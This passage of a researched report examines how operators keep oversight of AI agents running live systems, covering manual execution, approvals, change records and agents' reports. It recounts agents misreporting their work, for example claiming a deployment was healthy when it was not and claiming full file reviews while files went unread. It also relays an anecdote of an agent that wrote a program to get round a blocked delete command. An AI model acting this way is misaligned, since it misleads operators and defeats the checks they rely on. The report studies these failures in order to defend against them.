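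An approval step might have caught the wrong value, but only if the approver knew how many servers the job required. An agent would be less likely to mistype the number, but it could misunderstand which system the servers belonged to. These two reports show that having a person run the command isn't enough to protect a system, but not how often people make such slips, because companies publish long explanations only when the damage is severe.

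Neither company concluded that people should stop running such commands. AWS changed the tool so that it removes servers more slowly and blocks any removal that would leave a system with fewer than it needs. GitLab decided to focus on recovery and on making it clearer which machine an engineer is using. It noted in its report that a safer delete command protects only against accidental deletion, not against disk failure or the many other ways of losing data.

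Failed backups made GitLab's outage much worse. The daily backup program had been failing because it was the wrong version for the database, and the mail system had rejected its warning emails. Nobody had tested the backups because nobody was responsible for doing so. In this case, assigning someone to test the backups would have helped more than knowing who typed the delete command.

### When the agent is the more accurate one

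Human execution can also be worse when the agent's judgment is better than the operator's. Before Alexey Grigorev's agent deleted his course platform's database in February 2026, it had advised him not to manage his new website in the same Terraform setup as the platform. Grigorev rejected the advice to save perhaps $5 to $10 a month. If he had followed it, a single deletion probably could not have affected both sites.

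Agents are also less prone to some ordinary slips. An agent can compare two 300-line settings files without skipping a line, and it doesn't get tired late at night. The life-support students diagnosed faults more accurately with a program's help, as long as the program was right. An operator who does everything by hand loses this accuracy as well as the time an agent would save.

Operators who run commands themselves may not have to give up all the benefits of using an agent. The agent can still read the logs, compare the files, write the commands and check the result, while the operator only runs the commands. The difference in accuracy between operators running the commands and operators approving them for the agent to run should then be much smaller than the difference between a person working alone and an agent working alone.

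### Pointing and calling

The physical act of running a command might keep people's attention on what they are doing. Japanese railway workers have long used physical actions deliberately for this purpose, in a practice called *pointing and calling*. A worker looks at something such as a signal, points at it with an outstretched arm and says its name or state aloud. The practice has spread to factories and building sites.

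A safety guide from Japan's Ministry of Health, Labour and Welfare reproduces the results of a 1994 experiment at the country's Railway Technical Research Institute. People pressed the wrong button 2.38% of the time when they neither pointed nor called, 1.0% when they only called, 0.75% when they only pointed and 0.38% when they did both. Doing both therefore eliminated about five errors in six. Haga, Akatsuka and Shiroto (1996), in *Laboratory experiment for verifying the effectiveness of “finger-pointing and call”*, also found fewer errors.

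Other experiments help explain why pointing and calling works. A 2010 newsletter from Japan's transport ministry describes five by the same institute, each on a different way the routine might prevent mistakes. *Human error prevention effect of point and call check* (Shigemori, Sato and colleagues, 2013) also covers five such effects.

| Task | People | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Counting scattered dots | 29 | Pointing made the counts more accurate |
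| Remembering the colours of signals | 48 | Calling out helped people remember the previous signal but made them worse at remembering the one three back |
| Pressing a button quickly, but not when a stop signal appeared | 118 | Calling out reduced mistaken presses |
| Watching for rare signals for an hour | About 20 | Pointing with a bent arm and a quiet voice reduced errors, but a straight arm and a loud voice increased them |
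| Switching between two rules for choosing a number | 25 | Pointing reduced errors, and a one-second pause worked about as well |

If a one-second pause works about as well as pointing, some of the benefit may come from slowing down rather than from moving. An approval prompt with a short enforced delay might then focus attention about as well as typing the command does. The memory results suggest that calling out each signal fixed people's attention on that signal at the expense of earlier ones. An operator concentrating on typing one command might likewise lose track of the whole job.

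Shinohara, Naito and colleagues (2013), in *The effects of “finger pointing and calling” on cognitive control processes*, had 20 people judge pairs of digits by one of three rules. When the rule kept changing, people who pointed at the cue and called it out responded faster, with no change in accuracy. The researchers think the routine is most useful when a signal tells people to choose among several things they have memorised. They also warn that it slows people down, and that having to do it for many signals can cause tiredness and time pressure, which lead to errors.

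*Correlation between "Pointing and Calling" method in manufacturing and degree of fatigue* (Sudo and Kiyohara, 2020) found some of this tiredness in a medicine factory, where 30 workers pointed and called as usual for ten days and then three times as often for another ten. On a 100-point scale, tiredness rose by 2.4 points for the arms, 2.9 for the eyes and 3.9 for the mind. These increases are small, and something else may have caused them, because the busier period always came last. Nobody made an error in either period. But the site normally reports only about 17 accidents, incidents and near misses a year, or little more than one every 20 working days, so the study could not show whether the extra pointing and calling prevented any.

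People also tend to drop the routine. For a thesis at Osaka University, Hamaguchi (2021) watched 70 tasks on a building site that required pointing and calling, and did not see anyone do it. The workers all knew about it, and about 70% of those surveyed had received training. They mostly said they skipped it because nobody around them did it, they were in a hurry or the job was short. After about six weeks of training and encouragement, with Hamaguchi on the site, workers did it about 90% of the time. Two weeks after the experiment ended, they did it about 60% of the time.

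None of this research involved typing commands, and most of it measured simple responses over minutes. It suggests that a deliberate action can help people pay attention briefly, but helps less when they have to do it constantly. Anthropic describes the same problem with constant approval prompts. If operators had to type every command, typing would therefore probably become a habit. They are more likely to pay attention if they type only a few.

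Pointing and calling also suggests a better confirmation step. Railway workers may call out the state of a thing as well as its name. Before deleting data on machine B, a tool could require the operator to enter whether the machine is live or on standby, and refuse to continue if the answer is wrong. This would catch an operator whose belief about the machine's state is out of date, which typing "machine B" would not.

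### Operators who took commands back

After the deletion, Grigorev went back to running commands himself. He took away his agent's permission to run Terraform commands or write files. The agent now generates a plan, which he reviews before running the commands, including every destructive one.

In a later interview with Rootly, he said that if he had been working by hand, he would not have unpacked the old list of resources into the working folder and then told Terraform to delete everything on it. That is believable, though he said it after he knew what had happened.

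A better approval step might also have saved the database. Terraform normally shows which resources it is about to delete and waits for the person to type "yes". According to Grigorev's timeline, the command ran with automatic approval, which skips that step. A person running the command normally could have seen the live database on the list, but so could a person who was shown the list before approving the agent's command. The case is therefore stronger evidence against approving a deletion without seeing what it covers than for having a person type the command.

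Grigorev doesn't want to give up agents. He told Rootly that the work "would have taken me forever manually" and that he now relied on deletion protection, separate Terraform projects and independent backups. He also said he was probably still overconfident about his Terraform skills. That overconfidence would be a risk whenever he ran the commands himself.

Some engineers have written similar rules without describing an accident of their own. The engineer who blogs as 3h4x (2026) lets agents read everything and write freely where mistakes are easy to reverse. Agents may propose destructive actions but must never carry them out on their own. An action counts as destructive if it changes a live system, is hard to undo, or if a false report of its success would be harmful. The last test is unusual, and useful for situation awareness, because it covers what the operator would wrongly believe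 afterwards.

Software can enforce part of such a rule. A guide from Scalr, which sells tools for managing Terraform, gives settings that stop Claude Code from running Terraform's commands to apply changes, destroy resources or alter the list of resources. The agent can still preview changes. When the database tool Prisma detects an agent, it now blocks its most destructive commands until a person explicitly consents.

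Blocking a command by name may not stop an agent from getting the same result another way. In the Rootly interview, Grigorev repeats a story from Twitter in which an agent that could not use a delete command wrote a Python program to do the same thing. If only people should run a command, the agent also needs to be denied the password or key that the command requires.

Individuals and vendors recommend these rules, but nobody has measured whether they reduce accidents or keep operators better informed. Read strictly, 3h4x's rule also covers every change to a live system, including clearing the ticket service's logs. Whether that is worth a person's time depends partly on cost.

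### What two commands cost in a year

This example compares the yearly cost of human execution with that of human approval for two jobs on the ticket service. All the numbers are invented. An operator's time costs $90 an hour, an outage costs $10,000 an hour, and the operator has to take over without the agent once every ten years on average, or 0.1 times a year.

The operator clears old logs 500 times a year. Doing it by hand takes two minutes, and approving the agent's command takes 12 seconds. Either way, one clean-up a year goes wrong and costs $100 to fix. An operator who has only approved clean-ups knows a little less about the disks, so a takeover takes 12 minutes longer.

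The operator also switches the database from one machine to the other twice a year. Doing this by hand takes half an hour, while approving the agent's work takes a little over three minutes. An error causes a five-hour outage. The operator makes an error in 1% of switch-overs done by hand, compared with 0.5% when the agent does the work with approval. But an operator who has only ever approved switch-overs takes four hours longer to handle a takeover.

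| | Time | Errors | Slower takeover | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log clean-up by hand | $1,500 | $100 | $0 | $1,600 |
| Log clean-up with approval | $150 | $100 | $200 | $450 |
| Switch-over by hand | $90 | $1,000 | $0 | $1,090 |
| Switch-over with approval | $10 | $500 | $4,000 | $4,510 |

Approval is much better for the clean-up, mainly because it saves time. For the switch-over, having a person run the command is better, even though the person makes twice as many errors. Nearly all of the difference comes from the four extra hours in a takeover.

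Those four hours are the least certain number in the example. If approval lengthened a takeover by less than about 35 minutes, it would be the better arrangement for the switch-over too. No experiment has measured this delay for computer systems. In the Idaho plant simulation, approval did little harm after a fault, but the participants had all practised running the plant by hand, unlike an operator who has never switched a database over.

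The S3 outage suggests that unfamiliar recovery work can take a long time. AWS had not fully restarted the two affected systems in its larger regions for many years, and restarting them took longer than it expected. But S3 had also grown enormously over those years, so the outage can't show how much time more practice would have saved.

### Conditions that favour human execution

The same comparison works for any command. Human execution is cheaper when

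*n*(*t* + *eC*) < *qdV*

The left side is the yearly cost of having a person run the command, and the right side is the yearly saving. The operator does the job *n* times a year, and each time takes *t* dollars' worth of extra work. The operator's probability of making an error is higher by *e* than that of an agent working with approval, and each error costs *C*. Takeovers happen *q* times a year, and each would take *d* hours longer if the operator had only approved the agent's commands. Each of those hours costs *V*.

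For the switch-over, the left side is 2 × ($40 + 0.005 × $50,000) = $580, and the right side is $4,000. For the clean-up, the left side is $1,350 and the right side is $200.

There is a stronger case for having a person run a command when it is rare, because the operator spends the extra time only a few times a year. But someone who switches the database over once every five years will probably have forgotten much of the procedure by the next time, so doing it by hand may not help them take over from the agent much faster.

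A job the operator is likely to have to do in a takeover is also worth practising. For example, the operator may have no choice but to switch to the standby if the live machine fails. Renaming a report is less worth practising, even if the operator does it just as rarely.

*Hidden state* means facts that matter to a command but are not visible to whoever decides. If the operator knows something that the agent can't find out, the operator may make fewer errors than the agent, which would make *e* negative. For example, the theatre's manager may have said on the phone that a popular show goes on sale at noon, which makes 11:55 a bad time for a switch-over. If such facts made the agent wrong in 3% of switch-overs while the operator was wrong in 1%, human execution would be cheaper even if it did not improve takeovers.

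But the agent sometimes knows more about hidden state than the person does. It can read both machines' settings in a second, while the operator may be relying on what they remember from last month. Sometimes neither of them knows the important fact, and they need to check before either runs the command. Prisma describes how an agent's work on a single database field ended with 87 deleted tables because a settings file pointed to the live database. A person running the command by hand without opening that file could have made the same mistake.

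A person should run a hard-to-reverse command when they know something the agent doesn't, or when they need the practice. Many written rules treat being hard to reverse as enough reason by itself, but a mistake that is hard to undo makes *C* larger, which favours whoever makes fewer errors. The person in this example makes more errors, so if each failed switch-over cost $500,000 instead of $50,000, the left side would rise to $5,080 and approval would become cheaper. If the agent is more accurate and neither reason for human execution applies, it would be better for the agent to run the command and the operator to check it carefully.

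The formula treats a small chance of losing everything as equivalent to a steady small loss, an equivalence few businesses would accept. It also assigns the cost of a takeover to one command, although an operator's readiness comes from all the work they have done. If they already run five other database commands by hand, running a sixth may add little to their readiness.

### When another option is better

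For some jobs, making a change that is easy to undo is better than running or approving a risky one. Instead of deleting the old ticket data, the operator or the agent can move it to another folder and delete it a week later. A mistake then takes a few minutes to fix, so it hardly matters who runs the command. Moving old logs to another folder on the same disk frees no space, however, so they would have to go somewhere else.

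GitLab described its ideal as a system in which people can make mistakes but "easily and quickly recover", and added that this requires performing the recovery procedures regularly. Rehearsal can also give operators practice they don't get from approving an agent's commands. Suppose the agent carries out both real switch-overs with approval, and the operator practises by hand on a test copy for an hour twice a year. The approvals and the agent's errors cost $510, and the practice costs $180. If taking over then takes the operator only 15 minutes longer than it would take someone who does the real work by hand, that adds $250. The total is $940, compared with $1,090 for doing the real switch-overs by hand.

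The $150 difference leaves out the cost of maintaining a test copy, which could easily be higher. The test copy can also differ from the real service, so an operator who has rehearsed on it may still not know that the real machine B has a connection limit of 100. Operators therefore also need current information about the live machines.

Larger teams can avoid having anyone run commands directly on a live system. Grigorev told Rootly about Atlantis, a tool that applies changes to live systems only through an automated process. He thought it would be excessive for one person, who would end up approving their own requests. On a team, Atlantis makes the commands consistent and lets a colleague review them, but nobody gets practice running them.

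Sometimes there is no time to wait for a person. If machine A fails at 3 a.m. and the operator needs 20 minutes to wake up and log in, the delay alone costs about $3,300 at the outage rate in the example. It would usually be better to let software that the team has tested switch customers to machine B immediately. The operator can still do planned switch-overs by hand, at a quiet time of day with a colleague available, so that they know how to do one if the software fails.

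## Ways to keep the operator informed while the agent does the work

An agent may move a ticket service's customers to another machine at 3 a.m., while the operator is asleep. The operator usually finds out from a message the agent writes afterwards, so what they know in the morning depends on what that message includes.

The final messages that agents write leave out most of their work. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) compared coding agents' final messages with automatic logs of their actions, drawn from 5,851 sessions by developers working on their own projects. A message mentioned about one action in eleven, and an AI model that read only the message could reconstruct roughly a fifth of the log. Nobody needs to hear about every file an agent opened, but the messages covered no more of the work in sessions where the developer later had to correct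 something. The further an agent had strayed from its plan, the more its message tended to resemble the plan instead of the work.

### Records, previews and declared files

Operators depend less on what the agent tells them if other software records the work. Some products record the agent's commands. EnterpriseDB's *Inspecting a session v1*, for example, describes a list of every instruction an agent has given to a database. A tool from the software company Turso records changes instead, comparing the files after an agent's session with the originals and listing those that are new, modified or deleted.

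For Monday's work on the ticket service, a record of commands would include every command the agent used to inspect the system. It would also show the delete command, but not which files it deleted. A record of changes would show that the limit in machine A's settings file went from 100 to 200 and that more than 130 log files were deleted, the newest from last Monday. Programs that display changes usually also print a few neighbouring lines, so the operator might notice that detailed logging is on.

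A record of changed files would not show when the web process restarted. The only sign that machine B still has its old limit would be its absence from the record. No record of changes would mention the payment password or the backup disk, because the agent changed neither, so the operator also needs a short list of anything nearly full or about to expire.

Before a command runs, a *preview* lists what it would change. Terraform, for example, shows which resources it is about to delete. Suppose the agent is about to delete the ticket data on machine B, which the operator wrongly thinks is the standby. A preview could show how many files would be deleted and that one of them changed four seconds ago. The operator would probably wonder why a standby machine had just received new data.

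Previews require the operator's attention while the work waits, and they show only effects the tool can predict. A preview of a restart, for example, might not show that customers are halfway through a purchase. The closest evidence is an experiment by Hossain and colleagues, in which people approved fewer unsafe requests when they saw more information. But that information covered earlier instructions and steps, not predicted effects.

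Operators can also reduce how much they have to remember. A team can write the settings it wants in files and keep them under *version control*, which saves every past version with its author and date. Software then applies those settings to the machines. If one line sets the connection limit for both machines, nobody can update machine A and forget machine B. An operator who has forgotten the limit can look it up and see who changed it.

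These files describe how the machines should be set up. If the agent edits machine A directly, the file will be wrong about machine A, and so will an operator who relies on it. Software can regularly compare the files with the machines and report differences, but it is safer to also stop the agent from editing the machines directly. Alexey Grigorev lost his database while using Terraform, a tool of this general kind, because Terraform was working from the wrong list.

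| | What the operator sees | When | Attention needed | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Record of commands | Each instruction the agent issued | Afterwards | A lot, because many entries are only checks | What the commands did |
| Record of changes | What is different from before | Afterwards | Some | Problems the agent did not cause |
| Preview | What a command would change | Before it runs | A pause each time | Effects the tool can't predict |
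| Declared files | What the settings should be | Whenever the operator looks | Little | Whether the machines match |

The formula for stale beliefs gives a rough estimate of how much a good record of changes might help. The operator who delegated work on the ticket service registered 30% of changes, saw each item once every two months, and had about 19 stale beliefs among 40 items. If a record raised the 30% to 80%, the share of stale beliefs would fall to 0.2/1.5, or 13%, about 5 items. The operator would need about 150 extra checks of the system a month to get the same result without the record, compared with reading about 40 entries a month in it.

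Declaring settings in a file reduces the number of items the operator has to track. Suppose 24 of the 40 items are settings, 12 on each machine. If both machines share one file, the operator has 28 items to track and about 13 stale beliefs instead of 19, even without reading any records.

The 80% is an assumption, and nobody seems to have measured how many changes operators take in from such a record. The record would have to be clear, for instance by separating completed actions from cancelled ones, as Yan recommends, and the operator would have to read it attentively. Some of the students in Manzey and colleagues' experiment looked at the right readings and still didn't notice what the readings showed.

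### A map of what the agent has changed

A list of changes doesn't show how the changed parts fit together. In *Vibe-GUIDE*, Chou, Choudhuri and colleagues (2026) tested a display that tries to show this for code. It puts a map of the program beside the usual chat window, with about eight boxes at most, one for each main function. Labelled arrows between the boxes show, for example, that one part "feeds into" another. An AI model draws the map from the code and updates it after each change. Boxes blink while the agent works on the files behind them, and the ones it has changed stay highlighted until the developer's next request.

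The researchers randomly assigned eight developers to use this display and eight to use the same software without the map. All 16 used the agent to add three features to a text-formatting program, each building on the last. They then answered questions about the program for about 20 minutes. During the questions, everyone could still look at the code, and the first group could also look at the map.

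| Median result | With the map | Without the map |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding of the features they had built (out of 16) | 6.0 | 5.5 |
| Questions about how parts relate (out of 18) | 7.5 | 4.0 |
| Questions about exact places in the code (out of 5) | 0.5 | 2.0 |
| Time for the first task | 10.1 minutes | 9.5 minutes |
| Time for the second task | 10.3 minutes | 14.5 minutes |
| Time for the third task | 9.6 minutes | 11.9 minutes |

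The map made almost no difference to overall understanding, and both groups scored little more than a third of the points on features they had just built. Developers with the map seemed to know more about how the parts relate and less about where things are in the code, but the groups were so small that both differences could be due to chance. Chou and colleagues consider this a good trade-off, because people can search for a forgotten location but have to read a lot of code to work out how several parts fit together.

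The clearest difference was in pace. Developers without the map took a median of 4.5 minutes longer on the later tasks than on the first, compared with 0.4 minutes for those with it. The map may have saved developers from working out the program again for each task. But the researchers compared many measures and hadn't planned this comparison, so the result needs to be tested again.

The developers rated the map as taking slightly more mental work but no more effort overall. Developers with the map still wanted to see line-by-line changes and run tests, and all eight admitted accepting some changes without really checking them.

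The experiment tested developers' mental models of a program, not their awareness of a running system. A similar map of the ticket service might help with both. If machine A alone lit up on the map after Monday's work, the operator might think to ask about machine B.

### Taking the work back for a while

Displays don't help an operator who has stopped looking at them. *Effects of adaptive task allocation on monitoring of automated systems* (Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy, 1996) tested whether a short spell of manual work makes people more attentive afterwards. In three half-hour sessions of a flight simulation, participants steered and managed fuel by hand while an automated system handled the engines, and they were supposed to notice whenever that system failed.

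All three groups noticed few failures in the first 40 minutes. In the middle of the second session, one group took over the engine task for ten minutes. A second group did so only if they had been missing too many failures, and a third never did. After the period of manual control, the first two groups noticed significantly more failures than before, even though the machine was doing the task again.

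Ten minutes of manual work in an hour and a half isn't much. But the experiment followed people for only about 40 minutes afterwards, so it can't show whether the manual work would still help days later. The engine readings also stayed on the participants' screens throughout, whereas an operator whose agent works out of sight has more to catch up on.

Johnson (2025), in *Teaming With Technology*, pooled 35 studies of *adaptive automation*, in which people and machines exchange tasks during the work. Measures of safety, which included noticing failures, recovering from them and situation awareness, improved modestly, by about 0.30 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.05 to 0.55). Not all of the benefit comes from periods of manual work, since some of the systems took work away from people when they were busy. None of the studies measured whether people kept their skills over the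 long term. Two tested manual work soon afterwards, and one of them found a slight decline.

O'Hara and Higgins (2020) reviewed similar research for the US nuclear regulator in *Adaptive Automation*. They also found that exchanging tasks helped operators recognise and recover from failures, but called the research limited. The Idaho participants, who could choose what to hand over, were no better prepared for faults than those who approved actions. Operators may therefore need a fixed schedule for manual work.

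For the ticket service, the operator might check every item once a month without the agent. By the formula, this would reduce the 19 stale beliefs to about 11. If the operator also read a good record of changes, about 3 would remain.

Teams can also practise for incidents with the agent switched off. Someone might stop the web process on a test copy of the service, and the others would find the fault and move customers to the standby. This would exercise their skill and mental models, but they would learn nothing new about the live machines from it. To find outdated beliefs as well, each person could first write down which real machine is live, its connection limit and when the last backup ran, then check the answers against the live system.

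Nobody seems to have tested such exercises with teams that use agents. The best reason to expect them to work is that the Idaho participants got better at dealing with faults as they practised. However, a two-hour exercise for four people, held twice a year, takes 16 hours of work a year.

### Whether overseeing agents wears people down

The position paper by Mitchell and colleagues also recommends regular work without AI. Its main claim is that "oversight degrades the overseer". To oversee an agent well, people need attention, critical thinking and knowledge of the work. Relying on AI for a long time weakens all three because it gives people fewer reasons to look for evidence, question what they see or do the work themselves.

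Mitchell and colleagues think this could also make the agents worse, because developers use people's approvals to train and evaluate them. If tired people approve whatever is easy to read, training may favour confident, simple summaries, which people would then examine even less carefully.

The main claim has some support. Anthropic's testers refused fewer dangerous commands later in their sessions, and Shen and Tamkin's developers learned less when they used AI. But much of the research that Mitchell and colleagues cite is about people using AI to write, learn or make decisions, not about people supervising agents for months. It also doesn't separate the effects of overseeing from those of no longer doing the work. The difference matters in practice because tired operators need breaks, while operators who are out of practice need work to do by hand. The paper raises the possibility of an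 effect on training but doesn't demonstrate it.

The paper proposes several changes to the software that people use to supervise agents:

- People could record their own view before they see the agent's recommendation.
- At important moments, the software could ask what assumption an approval rests on.
- The agent could finish a unit of work and then show all the changes together.
- Software could check whatever doesn't need human judgement.
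- Developers could plant known errors in the agent's work to see whether people catch them.

Organisations could schedule breaks, rotate people between work with and without AI, and divide long periods of oversight among several people. They could also choose reviewers who don't benefit from approving the work, and drop productivity targets that discourage careful review. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that measuring how well people review is a form of workplace surveillance, and that employers could misuse it to judge performance.

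The paper reports no experiment, but other research partly tests three of its proposals. Students in the study by Manzey and colleagues became more careful after seeing the program fail early, and planted errors might have the same effect on operators. Anthropic's automatic reviewer blocked far more dangerous commands than people refused. The 1996 flight experiment supports regular manual work. Breaks, rotation and independent reviewers are sensible ideas from other kinds of work, but apparently nobody has tested them with people who supervise agents.

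Mitchell and colleagues answer three opposing views. The first is that the harm is exaggerated and people will adapt, as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine only returns results for people to judge, while an agent takes actions that people must follow as they happen. They also argue that agents are improving too fast for people to adapt. The first argument is convincing, but the second is less certain because experiments with developers have found anything from a large loss of understanding to none.

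Mitchell and colleagues disagree with the second view, that better tools and explanations will be enough. They agree that these are necessary, but point out that people need attention and judgement to use an explanation, and that no display can make up for an exhausting work schedule. The Vibe-GUIDE results fit this argument, since the developers with the map still accepted some changes without checking them.

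The third view is that oversight will become unnecessary as developers get better at making agents do what people want. Mitchell and colleagues reply that nobody has shown this will happen, and that an agent serving people with conflicting needs will always fail some of them. In the ticket service, even a perfectly well-behaved agent can lose its network connection, and then the operator has to take over.

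### When there is too much to read

Several of these remedies give more information to an operator who may already have too much. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich cite three user studies in which people found it cumbersome to check an agent's work using basic lists of its actions. A display designed to help them find errors raised their confidence more than their accuracy. *From Task to Intentionality Automation* (Simões-Marques, 2026) cites a review in which complex explanations increased mental workload and made information harder to process.

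The sessions that Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich studied averaged about 65 actions. For an operator with ten such sessions a day, a log of every action would have about 650 entries and take nearly an hour to read at five seconds each. About 0.3% of the actions looked hard to reverse, such as deleting a folder and everything in it. A list of only those would have about two entries a day, but it would leave out the new connection limit. A record of all changes would be between the two in length.

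Simões-Marques proposes arranging information in levels, from the purpose of the work down to the individual commands. The operator might first see "make room on machine A" and open the lower levels only if something looked wrong. This is a reasonable design, but Simões-Marques did not test it. It also depends on the top level being accurate, since few operators will open the lower levels if the top one looks fine.

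### Asking the agent instead of remembering

Perhaps operators don't need to know most of this. A capable agent can read both machines' settings in a second and explain what they mean. Its information is current, while an operator who did Monday's work by hand is relying on memory by Thursday. Amazon's agent diagnosed a fault in under 14 minutes, at an hour when the engineer would probably have been asleep. If asking the agent is that quick, spending time every week on keeping 40 facts up to date looks wasteful.

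Hildebrandt (2026), in *Governing the Transition to Action*, describes what an AI system would need to support operators well, using simulated air traffic control as the example. The system would continuously update its picture of the situation, keep a history and let people inspect both. It would also estimate what the operator already knows and warn them when its own information is unreliable. It would never issue commands to the systems it watches. Hildebrandt presents a design and has not shown that controllers perform better with it.

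Agent outages alone don't justify having the operator spend five minutes checking every working day, which would cost $1,650 a year in the operator's time. Suppose the agent is unavailable when the live machine fails, and the operator has to check all 40 items by hand at 30 seconds each. That takes 20 minutes, which costs about $3,300 at the $10,000 an hour assumed earlier for an outage. If this happens once every ten years, the average cost is $330 a year.

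That calculation could be too optimistic, because the agent and the ticket service may fail together. If both depend on the same network or login system, the agent is most likely to be unavailable when the operator needs it. A second agent would not help if it used the same network. The team should keep its records and settings files where people can reach them without an agent.

Wrong and incomplete answers are a bigger problem. In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) checked 435 agents' reports against logs of the work and found at least one false or unsupported claim in 37% of the reports. Some of the claims were about live systems. In a separate set of cases, where users had challenged a report and the agent had admitted the problem, one agent announced that a new version was "deployed and healthy" when the old version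 was still running. Another raised a default limit on search results from 100 to 20,000 and told the user to search again to see everything, but the search page still requested only 100.

Not all the mistakes were serious, and these reports were mostly about coding work. Still, dealing with the admitted problems took a median of about six minutes of recorded agent time and three more user messages. An operator would also have to notice the problem first.

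Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, tested a task closer to an operator's request to inspect a system. They asked agents based on 12 models to review sets of files, such as a cloud service's settings, and describe how they had done the review. In 68% of 1,140 runs, the agent left at least one file completely unread. In 80% of those runs, it either claimed to have read everything or didn't mention the unread files.

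When agents falsely claimed a complete review, they missed 58% of the planted defects, compared with 32% when they had looked at every file. Smyth and colleagues chose long, demanding reviews because shorter ones did not reliably cause the problem, and newer models have since come out. But a request to check that both machines have the same settings could easily become a long, demanding review.

Agents can also report accurately. In *AutoformBench* (2026), which tests them on formal mathematics, 2,959 of 2,969 reports about whether they had solved a problem were correct, and the other ten were false claims of success. A computer can check a formal proof exactly, which probably makes it easier for an agent to determine whether it has succeeded. An agent can check whether the web process is running in a similar way, but not whether everything is ready for tonight's sale.

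Agents that operate websites and desktop programs have done much worse. *CURA* (2026) found that when one agent claimed to have finished, it was right 81% of the time, compared with 45% for a weaker agent. The weaker agent reported failure 142 times, while the stronger one never did. In *Constructing Challenging Browser-Use Tasks by Controlled Environment Interventions* (2026), researchers sent an agent a false message that a product return had succeeded. The agent reported that the job was finished without checking the order's status.

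*Babysitting AI Agents* (2026) classifies users' reports of agent failures. In 10.3% of the reports, an agent misdescribed what it had done, and in another 3.2% it misdescribed the state of the system it was working on. These are shares of complaints, so they don't show how often agents make these mistakes.

Most of these studies examined what agents said about finished work. A direct question such as "what is machine B's connection limit?" should make the agent look again, and its answer may be more reliable. The operator can also ask for evidence. Yang and colleagues suggest that, for each claim, the agent should report what it checked, under what conditions, which record supports the claim and what remains unchecked. A good answer might give the limit in machine B's settings file, the time the agent read it, and a warning that the agent had not checked which limit the running process was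 using.

A second AI model can check the first one's report against the logs. Yang and colleagues' checker caught 87% of the false or unsupported claims, compared with 60% when they simply asked the same model to look for them. Other checkers may be much worse. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich had a smaller model judge 99 claims. It accepted 37 of the 63 that a person had rejected, so they drew no conclusions from its verdicts.

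Even a perfectly accurate agent can't answer a question that nobody asks. A standing request helps with things the operator doesn't know about, such as the expiring payment password. For example, the operator can ask every morning what has changed and what will need attention in the next two weeks. The operator may also be wrongly sure of something, such as which machine is live. Catching that mistake requires a check that runs whether or not anyone asks, like a preview that always shows whether the machine is live.

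The case for asking is therefore strong for details such as the connection limit, and weaker for the facts that tell an operator when to ask. For the ticket service, those might be:

- which machine is live
- whether the last backup works
- what the agent may do without approval
- what work it has left unfinished
- where to find the records if the agent is down.

Checking these five facts takes perhaps a minute a day. If each changes once a month and the operator otherwise notices only 30% of changes, the formula gives about a one-in-six chance that any of the five beliefs is out of date at a given moment. If the operator checked only once every two months, two or three of the five would usually be wrong.
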